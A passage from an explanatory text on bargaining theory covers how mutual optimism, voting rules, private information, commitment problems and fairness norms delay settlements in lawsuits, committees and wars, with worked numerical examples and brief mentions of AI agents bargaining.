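The 0.20 limit comes from the contract-zone test. In the middle row, parties who could have settled on the first day wait until the last because they might learn from new evidence. They stay just as optimistic while no evidence arrives, because it is equally likely to arrive whether or not the defendant is liable.

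Bargaining power also affects when the parties settle. If the plaintiff can claim a large part of the costs that the defendant saves by settling, S is higher when the trial is further away. Parties with low optimism then wait until a fixed time before the trial to settle, so postponing a distant trial only makes them wait longer. If the defendant is stronger, the parties settle at the start, just before the trial, or not at all, unless evidence arrives in between.

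Across many cases, Vasserman and Yildiz predict a cluster of settlements at the start, fewer as time passes, and another cluster at the deadline. As evidence of the late cluster, they cite a 1983 finding that 70% of civil cases in Arizona settled within 30 days of the trial date, and 13% on the date itself. But some models of private information predict the same U shape. Vasserman and Yildiz also make a sharper prediction, that the settlement rate among cases still open rises, and rises faster as the trial approaches. One of the two studies they cite found this pattern, while the other found that the rate declined slightly.

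They also predict that cases that settle will take longer to settle under the English rule, under which the loser pays both sides' costs, because it raises the stakes the parties disagree about. The evidence they cite is about how many cases go to trial, not how long settlements take. Malpractice suits in Florida that plaintiffs didn't drop were more likely to reach trial under the English rule, but a later study comparing courts under the two rules found no significant difference in the lawsuits people pursued.

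### Malpractice cases in Florida

The most direct attempt to test learning is Yasutora Watanabe's study of malpractice cases in Florida, the source of the 1.7-year average delay. As Yildiz describes it, partial evidence arrives at random in Watanabe's model, and each side adds it to an initial count, as A and B do. The parties in this model can settle after a delay, as many real litigants do, only if they learn. Otherwise they either settle on the first day or go to court. The fitted model gives an average of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, compared with 7.4 in the data.

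Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 96% on average, while defendants put the plaintiffs' chance at 30%. That makes y about 0.66, which is very large. These are the beliefs that make the model match the settlements, not forecasts collected from the litigants, and a different model can produce very different ones.

Antonio Merlo and Xun Tang provide such a comparison, using malpractice records from the same Florida source. In their model, the defendant makes one offer at a compulsory settlement conference and the case goes to trial if the plaintiff refuses. Merlo and Tang's preliminary estimates from 2016, based on 8,765 cases, were as follows:

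| Severity of the injury | Patient's estimate of the patient's chance | Doctor's estimate of the doctor's chance | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.457 | 0.576 | 0.033 |
| Medium | 0.558 | 0.466 | 0.024 |
| High | 0.884 | 0.161 | 0.045 |
| Death | 0.905 | 0.122 | 0.027 |

Watanabe's figure for y is about 15 times the largest of these. Merlo and Tang's statistical model rules out negative values of y, so their positive estimates are weak evidence that litigants are optimistic.

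In the published version, also called *Bargaining with Optimism*, Merlo and Tang (2019) again find that patients become more optimistic and doctors more pessimistic as injuries become more severe. They also find that joint optimism falls with severity, which the earlier figures don't clearly show. A patient who is almost certain of winning can still settle if the doctor expects to lose.

Both sides can make the same mistake. According to Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019), patients thought they were more likely to win against board-certified doctors, and those doctors were more pessimistic than others. Patients actually won more often against doctors without certification, although in the 2016 estimates the difference could have been due to chance. A mistake that both sides make to the same degree leaves y unchanged, so it doesn't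 stop them from settling.

Merlo and Tang can't test whether the parties learn, because their model has only one round of bargaining. They also considered the recorded dates of conferences and trials too unreliable to use, so they treated the wait for a trial as unknown and assumed it was the same for all cases filed in one county in the same month.

A third model is based on private information instead of optimism. Sieg (2000), in *Estimating a Bargaining Model with Asymmetric Information*, fitted it to malpractice records from the same source to explain regularities in the settlements. So although the Florida cases are compatible with learning, a good fit can't show that learning caused the delays.

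Vasserman and Yildiz do have an argument against relying on private information alone. If people start from a common prior, their forecasts should be right on average, however much each knows. In the survey by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, lawyers with at least ten years' experience put their chance of success at 63% on average but succeeded in 55% of cases. This suggests that priors differ, although lawyers with cases set for trial may be unusually overconfident. It doesn't show that the lawyers were waiting for the other side to learn.

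To find out, researchers would need to ask both sides of a case for their forecasts several times before it ends. If the parties are waiting to persuade each other, their forecasts should move closer after new evidence, such as an expert's report, but still differ somewhat when the parties settle. If they are hiding information, their forecasts should change in response to the other side's offers and refusals, even without new evidence.

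## Adding more parties and a voting rule

Coalition talks, debt restructurings and treaty negotiations often involve more than two parties. Two parties who stay optimistic for long enough settle immediately, but Ali showed that three or more may not. If every party has a veto and the group is optimistic enough, they can fail to agree at first, no matter how many rounds the negotiation has. Majority voting makes such a delay less likely.

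Larger groups behave differently because they can be more optimistic. With n parties, optimism (y) can reach n − 1, which is 1 for two parties, 2 for three and 9 for ten.

### How much optimism causes a delay

The perceived pie, S(t), follows the same rules as for two parties. If δS(t+1) is more than 1, the parties wait. Otherwise they agree, and

S(t) = 1 + y − δyS(t+1).

In the earlier example, parties A, B and C claim 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, so y is 0.35. With δ = 0.9, their demands add up to 1.215 when one more round remains and 1.094 when two remain, so they can't agree. When three remain, the total falls to 0.984 and a deal is possible. It stays possible in every earlier round, so the parties settle at once in any negotiation of four rounds or more.

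Ali proved that this happens whenever δy is at most 1. Suppose S(t+1) is between 1 and 1/δ, so the parties can agree in round t. S(t) is then largest when S(t+1) is 1, which gives 1 + y(1 − δ). They can also agree one round earlier if this is no more than 1/δ, and that condition simplifies to

δy ≤ 1.

If this condition holds, a deal in one such round guarantees a deal in every earlier round. With two parties the condition always holds, because y can't exceed 1.

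If δy is more than 1, the guarantee fails. To see why a delay must eventually appear, let S* be the value of the perceived pie that stays the same from one round to the next, (1 + y)/(1 + δy). The rule for rounds with a deal can then be written as

S(t) − S* = −δy(S(t+1) − S*).

Each step backward moves the perceived pie to the other side of S* and multiplies its distance from S* by δy, the slope of the rule. If the slope is below 1, the distance shrinks and the parties can always agree. The distance grows when the slope is above 1, until the perceived pie exceeds 1/δ and the parties can't agree in the round before.

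The sign changes because parties who expect little from the next round will accept a small share now, which leaves a lot for the proposer. Optimistic parties each expect to be that proposer, so they expect a lot from the current round. The more optimistic they are, the more their expectations swing from one round to the next.

Exceptions require an exact coincidence. In one of Ali's examples, five parties each give themselves a 95% chance of making each offer and δ is 0.4, so δy is 1.5. The perceived pie reaches exactly S*, which is 1.9, and stays there, so the parties settle immediately in any negotiation of three rounds or more. If δ were 0.41, a nine-round negotiation would begin with a delay.

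Ali describes optimism above the threshold as extreme. The shares of offers that the parties each expect to make must add up to more than 1 + 1/δ, which is over twice the possible total. But in a large group, each party needs to be only moderately confident. With δ = 0.9, the average expected share has to exceed 70% among three parties, 42% among five and 21% among ten.

### Three parties and five dates

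In Ali's main example, three parties can agree on any of five dates, numbered 0 to 4. Each is certain that it will make every offer, so y is 2. With δ = 0.57, δy is 1.14, just above the threshold. Working backward from the last date gives these results:

| Date | Least each party would accept | Total for all three | Is a deal possible? | What each expects at the start of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
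| 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.570 | 1.710 | No | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.975 | Yes | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.599 | Yes | 0.601 |
| 0 | 0.342 | 1.027 | No | 0.342 |

On date 4 the proposer takes everything, so on date 3 each party wants 0.57 and they can't agree. On date 2 refusing therefore means waiting two more rounds, and the parties barely manage to agree, with the proposer keeping only 0.35. That makes waiting for date 2 unattractive, so on date 1 the other parties accept 0.20 each and the proposer keeps 0.60. On date 0 each party expects to get that 0.60 on the next date and won't accept less than 0.342 today, so they refuse even an equal split, which would give each of them 0.333. They reach agreement on date 1, after losing 43% of the surplus.

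Adding rounds doesn't solve the problem. Working backward from the last round shows that rounds in which the parties can agree alternate with rounds in which they can't, except close to the end. With 51 rounds, the parties again wait until date 1, whereas with 52 they would settle at once.

Ali calls a round "ripe" for agreement if the parties reach a deal in it. In a ripe round, the parties know they won't be able to agree in the next one, so refusing would mean waiting two rounds. The others therefore accept about 0.20 each, and the proposer keeps about 0.60. One round earlier, each party is waiting to be that proposer, which causes a stalemate. That stalemate makes the round before it ripe.

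The pattern settles into this simple alternation when y is between 1/δ and 1/δ², or 1.75 and 3.08 in the example. Ali's simulations suggest that greater optimism produces longer cycles and eventually an apparently chaotic pattern, but he did not prove this. Above the threshold, agreement on the first day can depend on whether the negotiation has an odd or even number of rounds. An outside observer will rarely know enough to predict whether the parties will agree that day.

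These delays don't require a deadline or lasting optimism. Suppose three parties are each certain of making the next round's offer, but agree that each has a one-third chance in every later round. With δ = 0.9, the next proposer will have to give the other two 0.30 each and will keep 0.40. Each party therefore wants 0.36 today, for a total of 1.08, which is more than the 1 available. They wait one round, even though they disagree only about who will make the next offer. Ali's results imply that they could settle immediately if they agreed about the odds for enough early rounds and disagreed only about distant ones.

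### What the delay costs

Ali simulated negotiations of 51 or 52 rounds in which all the parties were equally confident:

| Parties | Each party's estimate of its own chance | δ | Rounds of delay | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| 6 | 90% | 0.9 | 3 | 27% |
| 7 | 90% | 0.8 | 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.7 | 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.7 | 1 | 30% |
| 6 | 90% | 0.25 | 1 | 75% |
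| 7 | 90% | 0.2 | 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.12 | 1 | 88% |

The largest losses come from a single round of delay. Ten parties lose 88% of the surplus because, in the model, the surplus shrinks by that much between one offer and the next, which would be unusual. The first two rows, where the surplus shrinks by 10% per round, are more realistic for most negotiations.

There is also a limit on how many rounds the parties will wait. In a long negotiation, the perceived pie in a ripe round is at most 1 + y(1 − δ). The parties will wait k rounds for it only if

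δᵏ(1 + y(1 − δ)) > 1.

Since 1/δᵏ is at least 1 + k(1 − δ), this requires k to be less than y. Three parties therefore wait at most one round, and ten at most eight.

This is why the loss vanishes when the parties make offers often. Suppose a surplus loses 10% of its value each month, and each of three parties is certain that it will make every offer. If they meet once a month, they may wait a month and lose 10%. If they meet daily, they wait at most a day and lose about 0.35%. As with two parties, the proposer can claim very little when offers are frequent.

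The limit does not apply if the last round is close. As in the two-party case, the parties may then wait for that round even if they lose up to y/(1 + y) of the surplus by waiting, which can be 67% for three parties and 90% for ten. So if power is redrawn each round and nobody learns anything, lasting optimism causes a group large losses mainly when a deadline is near or when its members can rarely exchange offers, as in a conference that meets once a year.

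### What changes under majority rule

So far every party has had a veto. Ali also considered rules under which m of the n parties must consent, including the proposer. He assumed that the parties are alike, so each gives itself a chance of (1 + y)/n. The proposer buys the m − 1 votes it needs by offering those parties the value of waiting, and chooses them at random. The rest get nothing. If V is what each party expects in a round with a deal, and V′ is what it expects in the next round,

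V = (1 + y)/n − δyV′(m − 1)/(n − 1).

The slope is now δy(m − 1)/(n − 1), so the parties settle at once in every sufficiently long negotiation if

δy ≤ (n − 1)/(m − 1).

Under unanimity, m equals n and the threshold is 1, as before. For a bare majority of an odd number of parties, the threshold is 2. Three parties can never exceed 2, because y is at most 2 and δ is less than 1.

Larger groups can exceed it, but only if they are more confident than under unanimity. For five parties with δ = 0.9, the rule makes this difference:

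| Votes needed, out of five | Threshold for δy | Average claim above which delay can occur |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 42% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 64% |

Applied to the example with three parties and five dates, majority rule removes the delay:

| Date | Unanimity: total for all three | Deal? | Majority: total for two | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.710 | No | 1.140 | No |
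| 2 | 0.975 | Yes | 0.650 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.599 | Yes | 0.770 | Yes |
| 0 | 1.027 | No | 0.701 | Yes |

The parties settle on date 0. The proposer keeps 65%, its partner gets 35% and the third party gets nothing. If only two dates remained, they would still wait, because even two parties would together want more than the whole surplus.

Ali attributes the effect of majority rule to the fear of exclusion. A party that refuses an offer today may be left out of tomorrow's deal, so it accepts less now. That fear has no effect in this example because each party is certain that it will make the next offer. The delay disappears because the proposer has to satisfy one other party instead of two. The fear matters more when the parties are less confident. A party that gives itself a 50% chance of making the next offer thinks there is a 25% chance that it will get nothing if the others reach a deal in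 that round.

Majority rule speeds up agreement but harms whoever is left out, and this can happen to AI agents too. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had GPT-4.1 play all three members of a committee in games where their interests conflicted. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 proposals, each of which left at least one member worse off, while unanimity passed only two, both of which benefited everyone.

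### Evidence on the fear of exclusion

In Nageeb Ali's model, every delay is wasteful because the surplus only shrinks. If the surplus may grow, the same fear can make a group settle too early. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2022) tested this with three-person committees in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*. Each committee began with $24 to divide. If it failed to agree, the game had a 20% chance of ending with nothing for anyone. Otherwise the committee got another round, with a budget equally likely to be $24 or a larger amount ($48 in some sessions and $96 in others).

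In both cases a committee does better on average by waiting for the larger budget. With $48 at stake, waiting is worth $32 in total, compared with $24 now. Under unanimity, everyone expects a share of the larger budget, so theory predicts that they will wait. Under majority rule, a member who is offered part of the $24 may take it for fear of getting none of the $48. Theory therefore predicts that committees under majority rule will wait in the $96 sessions but not in the $48 sessions.

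| Larger budget | How often unanimous committees passed up $24 | How often majority committees passed up $24 |
|---|---|---|
| $48 | 80% | 54% |
| $96 | 95% | 75% |

Majority committees were more willing to take the small budget, as the theory implies. But in the $48 sessions they waited about half the time, although the theory predicts they never would. Agranov and colleagues attribute this to people sharing more equally than the theory predicts, which makes exclusion less of a threat. Committees that discussed fairness in these sessions were also more likely to wait. The researchers did not control what people discussed, so the discussions may not have caused the waiting. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if fear of exclusion discouraged waiting.

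Waiting raised earnings when the larger budget was $96. In the published version, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) report that unanimous committees earned $56.25 on average and majority committees $47.13. When the larger budget was $48, both earned about $26, partly because more of the unanimous committees' games ended early by chance. A group choosing a voting rule should therefore consider whether the surplus is likely to grow.

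The participants knew that each member was equally likely to propose, so the experiment tests the fear of exclusion but not Ali's claim about optimism. The same is true of experiments by Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg, who found that committees dividing a fixed budget took longer to agree under unanimity. That result fits Ali's ranking of the two rules, but it could have other causes, such as members committing in advance to refuse low offers.

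A party that might be left out isn't always more willing to settle. Yildiz describes an example by Alberto Galasso in which a firm will build a factory in one of two neighbouring cities. Suppose the factory is worth 1 to the city that gets it and 0.8 to its neighbour through spillovers, and δ is 0.9. The firm makes one city an offer, and if the city refuses, there is one more round in which the firm may approach either city. In that round, the firm and any city it approaches each expect half the surplus.

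If the first city thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm will come back to it, waiting is worth 0.585 to the city and 0.45 to the firm. These add up to more than 1, so the two can't agree. If the city puts that chance at 80%, waiting is worth only 0.504 to it, and they can agree. Greater confidence that the firm will return makes the city willing to accept less, because it would rather benefit from its neighbour's factory for free. If the city gained nothing from a neighbour's factory, the same confidence would make it demand more. With several parties, the effect of optimism therefore depends on what each one is optimistic about.

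### Can people reason this far ahead?

Ali concedes that people could hardly follow his cycles literally, since they would have to reason backward through dozens of rounds. Later experiments suggest that even three rounds are difficult. Ali treats the cycles as a metaphor for the stalemates and ripe moments of real negotiations.

Ali and three colleagues ran one of these experiments and reported it in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*. In the paper's example, Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar by majority vote. Alice makes the first offer, Bob the second and Carol the third, and each gets a fixed default payment if all three offers fail. Alice can take virtually the whole dollar, even though Carol seems strong because she makes the last offer. In the last round, Carol would buy the vote of whichever of the other two has the lower default payment. If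 that is Alice, Bob can win her vote first, in the second round. If it is Bob, Alice expects nothing from the last round, so Bob can keep the whole dollar in the second. Either way Carol gets nothing in the second round, so she should accept almost any offer Alice makes in the first.

In the laboratory, the first proposer in the three-round games got less than half on average. When students at the University of California, Irvine, offered a share to only one partner in the three-round games with a known order, they chose the weaker one 54% of the time, close to chance. Students at Caltech did better but also struggled as the games got longer. When they made an offer to the weaker partner alone, they kept 77% on average in one-round games and just over 50% in three-round games. Voters also cared more about fairness in the longer games.

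These results are a problem for Ali's cycles. In a ripe round, the proposer keeps 60% only because the other two realise how weak they are and accept 20% each. If they don't realise this, the proposer keeps less, and the parties have less reason to wait for that round. A preference for fairness could also end the stalemate on date 0, when each party refuses an equal share of 33.3% because it expects 34.2% from waiting.

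The parties must also know exactly how many rounds remain to tell a ripe round from a stalemate. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* points out that a negotiating committee may know the date and still follow a mandate that doesn't depend on how many chances to agree are left. Such a committee would accept the same offers in every round, whereas the parties in Ali's model keep changing what they will accept.

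### Hidden beliefs

Ali assumes that each party's estimate is common knowledge, which is a stronger assumption in a large group because everyone has to know how confident everyone else is. He expects private information to make delays worse but leaves that question to later research. If estimates were private, each party would also have a reason to exaggerate its optimism, as in the two-party case.

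It may be impossible to say anything general about how parties bargain when their beliefs are hidden. Jonathan Weinstein and Yildiz proved that predictions can depend on tiny doubts about what others believe. For any date and any division of the surplus, there is a situation almost identical to Rubinstein's two-party game in which the only reasonable outcome is to wait until that date and then agree on that division. A researcher who wants to predict a delay therefore has to model the particular negotiation.

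### Negotiations without a final date

When the negotiation has no last round and there are three or more patient parties, any division of the surplus can be an equilibrium, because the parties can punish anyone who departs from it. Economists usually narrow the possibilities by considering only stationary equilibria, in which the parties behave the same way in every round. Ali found that his game has just one stationary outcome, and that the parties always agree immediately.

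Above the threshold, however, there is little reason to single out that outcome. If the same three parties have δ = 0.57 but no final date, they settle at once in the stationary equilibrium, and each expects 0.47. They could also treat every second date as ripe and refuse all deals on the others. Each then expects 0.61 if the first date is ripe and they settle at once, or 0.35 if it isn't and they wait one round. All three patterns are equilibria, and the model doesn't determine which one the parties will follow. Below the threshold, only the stationary outcome remains if the parties ignore how others behaved in earlier rounds.

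Requiring stationary behaviour doesn't completely solve the problem in more general games either. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) examines games in which some parties can make a deal without the others, and the size of the surplus depends on who joins. Different stationary equilibria of the same game can then have different expected payoffs, and in one example with three parties this happens even though they always agree at once. Ali's voting result is similarly limited because it covers only equilibria in which identical parties behave alike, and Peter Norman had shown that games of this kind also have other equilibria.

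### Partial agreements

In Ali's unanimity game, nobody gets anything until everyone agrees. Real groups can often settle some issues first, or let a few members start without the rest. Ali suggested studying whether optimists would still delay if they had these options.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models binding agreements that parties build up in stages. Under its conditions, the threat of delay determines which proposals the parties accept, but they never delay. The parties assign the same probabilities to what will happen next, so the result doesn't settle Ali's question. Partial agreements could reduce what the parties lose in a stalemate by letting them collect some of the surplus early. They could also change each party's power in later rounds, and optimists could disagree about those changes too.

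## Ruling out other causes of a stalled negotiation

A union and a firm that have gone a year without a contract may disagree about their relative power. But the firm may also be hiding its order book, or the union's leaders may have promised members never to accept less than 5%. In each case, an outsider would see both parties turning down offers while the delay costs them money. The cause matters because the remedies differ. For example, a neutral forecast could help parties who disagree about their power, but not parties who don't trust each other's promises.

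The contract-zone test gives a mediator a first check. If the amounts that the parties privately expect from refusing, in today's value, add up to no more than the surplus, differing beliefs about power can't explain the refusal. If they add up to more, the parties do disagree, but one of them may simply know something that the other doesn't. Further signs help to separate the possible causes, and several causes can operate at once:

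| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Differing beliefs about power | Each side knows the other's forecast and keeps its own, and both expect the stall | Give both sides the same evidence; the gap remains |
| Private information and bluffing | A party doesn't know whether the other will refuse its offer | Have a trusted expert verify the hidden facts; the gap closes |
| Shifting power | The parties agree on the odds, but one is in a hurry and the other isn't | Ask whether they would sign if an outsider enforced the later terms |
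| A reputation for stubbornness | Neither side moves until one gives in completely | Ask what each expects from holding out; the answers add up to less than the surplus |
| Incompatible commitments | A party would take the offer if it were free to | Ask what it would accept if its earlier promises lapsed |
| Uncertainty about the other's strategy | A party holds back an offer that it would be happy to see accepted | Collect offers secretly and reveal them only if they are compatible |
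| Different ideas of fairness | A party refuses terms that are better than what it expects from refusing | Compare the least it would accept with its own forecast |

### Hidden facts and bluffing

Political scientists have studied these causes most closely in the case of war, which many treat as a failed negotiation. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from a version of Hicks' paradox, which is that any war leaves both sides worse off than if they had agreed on the same outcome without fighting. Fearon argues that only two things are likely to stop rational leaders from finding such a deal. The leaders may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

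Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100, and both put A's chance of winning a war at 50%. A war would cost A 20. It would cost B either 5 or 35, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and B accepts it or fights. If a war would cost B 5, B expects 45 from fighting and will give up at most 55. If it would cost B 35, B expects 15 and will give up as much as 85. A can demand 55 and be sure of peace, or demand 85 and risk a war that would leave it with only 30 on average. If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, demanding 85 gets it 57.5 on average, so it makes that demand and accepts a 50% chance of war, even though the two states agree about their relative strength.

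B can't solve the problem by announcing how much it would lose by fighting. If A made a smaller demand whenever B claimed to be ready to fight, B would always claim this, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon's example is the crisis before the First World War. On July 21, 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, and doing so can itself make war more likely.

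Sometimes a party can't reveal its strength without giving up some of it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Although the two estimates add up to nearly 1.5, which looks like mutual optimism, Fearon traces much of the disagreement to private information. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. It could not have convinced the Russians without explaining how it planned to win, which would have helped them prepare.

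Yildiz stresses that delays caused by differing beliefs can be told apart from those caused by private information by whether both parties know in advance that they will wait. They do know this when optimism causes the delay. Private information makes a delay possible but not certain, because a party that was sure of a refusal would usually make a different offer. A mediator can therefore ask each side privately whether it expects the next offer to fail. In the example, A would say there is a 50% chance, while two parties waiting for an election would both say they don't expect a deal before it. The answers are less clear evidence of the cause when information arrives at random, as in Vasserman and Yildiz's lawsuits, where the parties may know that they will wait but not for how long.

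*War Is in the Error Term* similarly concludes that whether a war breaks out in a particular case is partly a matter of chance, because Fearon's conditions are necessary for a war between rational states but not sufficient. If a historian could have predicted a breakdown from facts that both sides knew at the time, private information is a weaker explanation for it.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

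Parties can also fail to agree when they have the same information and the same beliefs. Goldstein makes this point in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, citing Robert Powell, a political scientist who studied how expected changes in power lead to war. Suppose A and B have an income of 1 to divide this year and another 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both years' income, but the war destroys 20% of it. They agree that A would have a 90% chance of winning now and a 10% chance next year.

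A expects 0.9 × 1.6, or 1.44, from fighting now. The most that B can offer it this year is the whole income of 1. Next year B can expect 0.72 from a war, so it won't leave A more than 0.28. A can therefore get at most 1.28 from peace, so it attacks. Both would be better off if B gave A all of this year's income and 0.6 next year. A would get 1.6, and B would get 0.4 instead of the 0.16 it expects from war now. But once B is stronger, it will do better by fighting than by keeping this promise.

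Optimism about future power makes both parties want to wait, because each expects its relative power to grow. Here, only B wants to wait, while A wants to act immediately. A mediator can also ask whether the parties would sign if a court or a powerful ally could enforce next year's terms. If they would, their beliefs about power are not preventing a deal.

The size and speed of the change also matter. If A's chance of winning fell only to 70%, it could get at least 1.56 from peace by taking this year's income and would have no reason to attack. Goldstein reports that Fearon later similarly concluded that rational parties can often keep bargaining through a gradual shift in power but may be unable to through a sudden one. The problem also arises when the parties divide a source of power, such as high ground on a border, because whoever gets it can demand more later.

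Fearon also considers the possibility that the parties can't divide what they are fighting over. He finds this less convincing, because they can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another issue or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

### Stubbornness, real and pretended

Some negotiators really won't move from their first demand, and others gain by imitating them. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled this in 2000. Suppose two parties each demand 0.6 of the surplus, and a settlement loses 5% of its value with each month of delay. A party that gives in gets 0.4, so it loses 0.02 by waiting another month, but it gains 0.2 if the other gives in first. A flexible party is therefore willing to hold out only if the other has about a 10% chance of giving in each month. If each side starts with a 5% chance of being inflexible,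 the contest can last 30 months before every flexible party has given in.

A flexible party expects only 0.4 from this contest, because holding out gets it no more on average than giving in at once. Two flexible parties together expect 0.8, which is less than the surplus, whereas optimists who refuse a deal expect more than the surplus in total. A contest of stubbornness also ends with one side accepting the other's original demand, while optimists who have learned from new evidence can settle in between. But private forecasts may be hard to obtain, because a party that is pretending to be inflexible won't want even a mediator to know that it would give in.

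A party can also commit in advance to rejecting any deal below a certain level, for example by telling voters that it will. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2020) studies what happens when every member of a group can attempt this before each round. A commitment that holds forces the party to reject any smaller share, but each commitment has some chance of failing. The proposer is chosen at random and is never bound by its own commitment. No party has private information, and everyone agrees that each party has the same chance of proposing.

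When a deal requires unanimity, the parties often commit to demands so high that some of the commitments must fail before they can agree. Suppose each commitment holds half the time, and a deal requires every party's commitment to fail except the proposer's, which doesn't bind. Three parties then have a 1 in 4 chance of agreeing in each round and need four rounds on average. Five parties have a 1 in 16 chance in each round. Miettinen and Vanberg think this fits the long delays in world trade talks, climate negotiations and European tax policy, all of which have required unanimity.

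In the model of incompatible commitments, the delay disappears if the group can leave out even one member, because a party that commits to a high demand becomes more expensive to include and the others leave it out. In Ali's model, optimism can still cause a delay when four out of five parties can decide, but it takes more optimism than when all five must agree. So if a group remains stuck after it gives up the veto, incompatible commitments of this kind are a less likely cause.

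### Misjudged strategies and rival ideas of fairness

In the models of Yildiz and Ali, the parties disagree about who will make the offers but correctly predict how the others will respond. In 2019 Amanda Friedenberg showed that delays can occur when the parties are unsure how the others will respond, even if they agree about everything else. Suppose a seller would be happy to get £60,000 for a house. She fears that if she names this price, the buyer will take it as a sign of weakness and expect to pay £55,000. The buyer has the same worry about offering £60,000, so neither mentions the price that would suit them both. Friedenberg calls this second-order optimism, because each is worried about making the other more optimistic.

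A negotiation can stall because the parties are afraid of what their offers would reveal. The sign of this is that a party won't make an offer it wants the other to accept. A mediator can test for it by collecting offers in secret and announcing them only if they are compatible. If the parties settle under this procedure, they probably had this fear. The test can't show exactly what they feared, since a party with private information may also prefer to keep its offers secret.

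People may also turn down a deal because they consider it unfair. Suppose one plan would give A 80 and B 40, another would give each of them 50, and each will get 20 if they don't agree. A favours the plan with the larger total and B favours the equal one. Either plan would leave both parties much better off than no deal, but each may refuse the other's plan on principle, even if they agree entirely about what will happen without a deal. In 2021 Julian Stastny and colleagues identified this as a problem for AI agents, which may learn different norms of fairness from different developers and then fail to cooperate.

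To detect whether a party is defending a principle, a mediator needs to know the least each party would accept and what it expects to get by refusing. A risk-averse party should accept somewhat less than it expects to get by refusing, so one that insists on more may be defending a principle. Parties can also defend principles and disagree about their relative power in the same negotiation, as they did in the Texas accident experiment.

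### The dispute over mutual optimism

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether optimism can cause a negotiation to stall, at least between rational parties. The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote in 1973 that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". As with lawsuits, if both sides are confident enough of winning, no division can satisfy them both.

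Fearon accepts the arithmetic but asks how rational leaders could arrive at such estimates. Nationalism or wishful thinking may bias them, which was Blainey's own explanation. War is also complicated, so experts with the same facts may reach different conclusions. Finally, each side may have secrets. Fearon counts only this last explanation as fully rational, following the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. This is in effect the common-prior assumption. Leaders should also realise that the other side has secrets and treat their own estimates with caution. Fearon therefore asks why they don't share what they know, and answers that they have reasons to bluff.

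Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, go further and argue that even secrets can't produce a war through mutual optimism. They illustrate this with a bet. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins one unit from the other, and each pays a small fee. With a 4, Alice seems to have a good bet, since Bob is more likely to have a lower number than a higher one. But Bob will reason the same way and won't play with less than a 4, so with a 4 Alice can at best tie. She should play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, which makes a 5 a bad bet. That leaves only a 6, and two players with a 6 would tie and lose their fees. So neither should ever play, because the other's willingness to play is evidence of a high roll.

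Their theorem extends this reasoning to war. It assumes a common prior, that a war happens only if both sides choose it, and that the outbreak of war is common knowledge between them. Consider all the situations in which both would fight. Let P₁ and P₂ be the sides' average chances of winning in those situations, R₁ and R₂ the average shares they would get from a settlement, and c₁ and c₂ their average costs of fighting. Both sides will fight only if

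P₁ ≥ R₁ + c₁ and P₂ ≥ R₂ + c₂.

The chances of winning and the shares each add up to 1, so adding the two conditions gives 1 ≥ 1 + c₁ + c₂, which is impossible if war costs anything.

Fey and Ramsay show that the result still holds if leaders reason imperfectly, by ignoring unwelcome news or failing to notice what the absence of a report implies. It can fail if a leader is so deluded that they rule out the true state of the world.

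In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) object to the assumption that war needs both sides' consent, because it implies that one state can impose peace on another that would rather fight. They argue that the standard models already explain how optimism leads to war. A state that believes it is strong either demands more and accepts a greater risk of refusal, as A does when it demands 85, or takes dangerous steps to prove its strength. They also find two of the theorem's assumptions implausible, and show that if either is relaxed, enough optimism makes war possible.

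Fey and Ramsay had anticipated an example like this. When B refuses to give up 85, A learns that a war would cost B only 5. A now expects 30 from fighting and B expects 45, so both would prefer an equal split. They fight only because A can't take back its demand. Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism isn't the cause, since A is no longer optimistic when the war begins. If the leaders had a hot line, one of them would call to avoid the war. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they add that when either side can start a war alone, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other.

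In 2004, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam had instead dropped the assumption of a common prior. Suppose Alice and Bob haven't rolled their dice yet, each thinks the dice favour them, and each knows the other thinks so. Alice already expects Bob to want to play, so she learns nothing when he agrees, and the bet goes ahead. Fey and Ramsay concede that differing priors can lead to war. They prove that such a game is equivalent to one in which the parties share a prior but process information imperfectly, and they prefer that version because it explains where the disagreement comes from.

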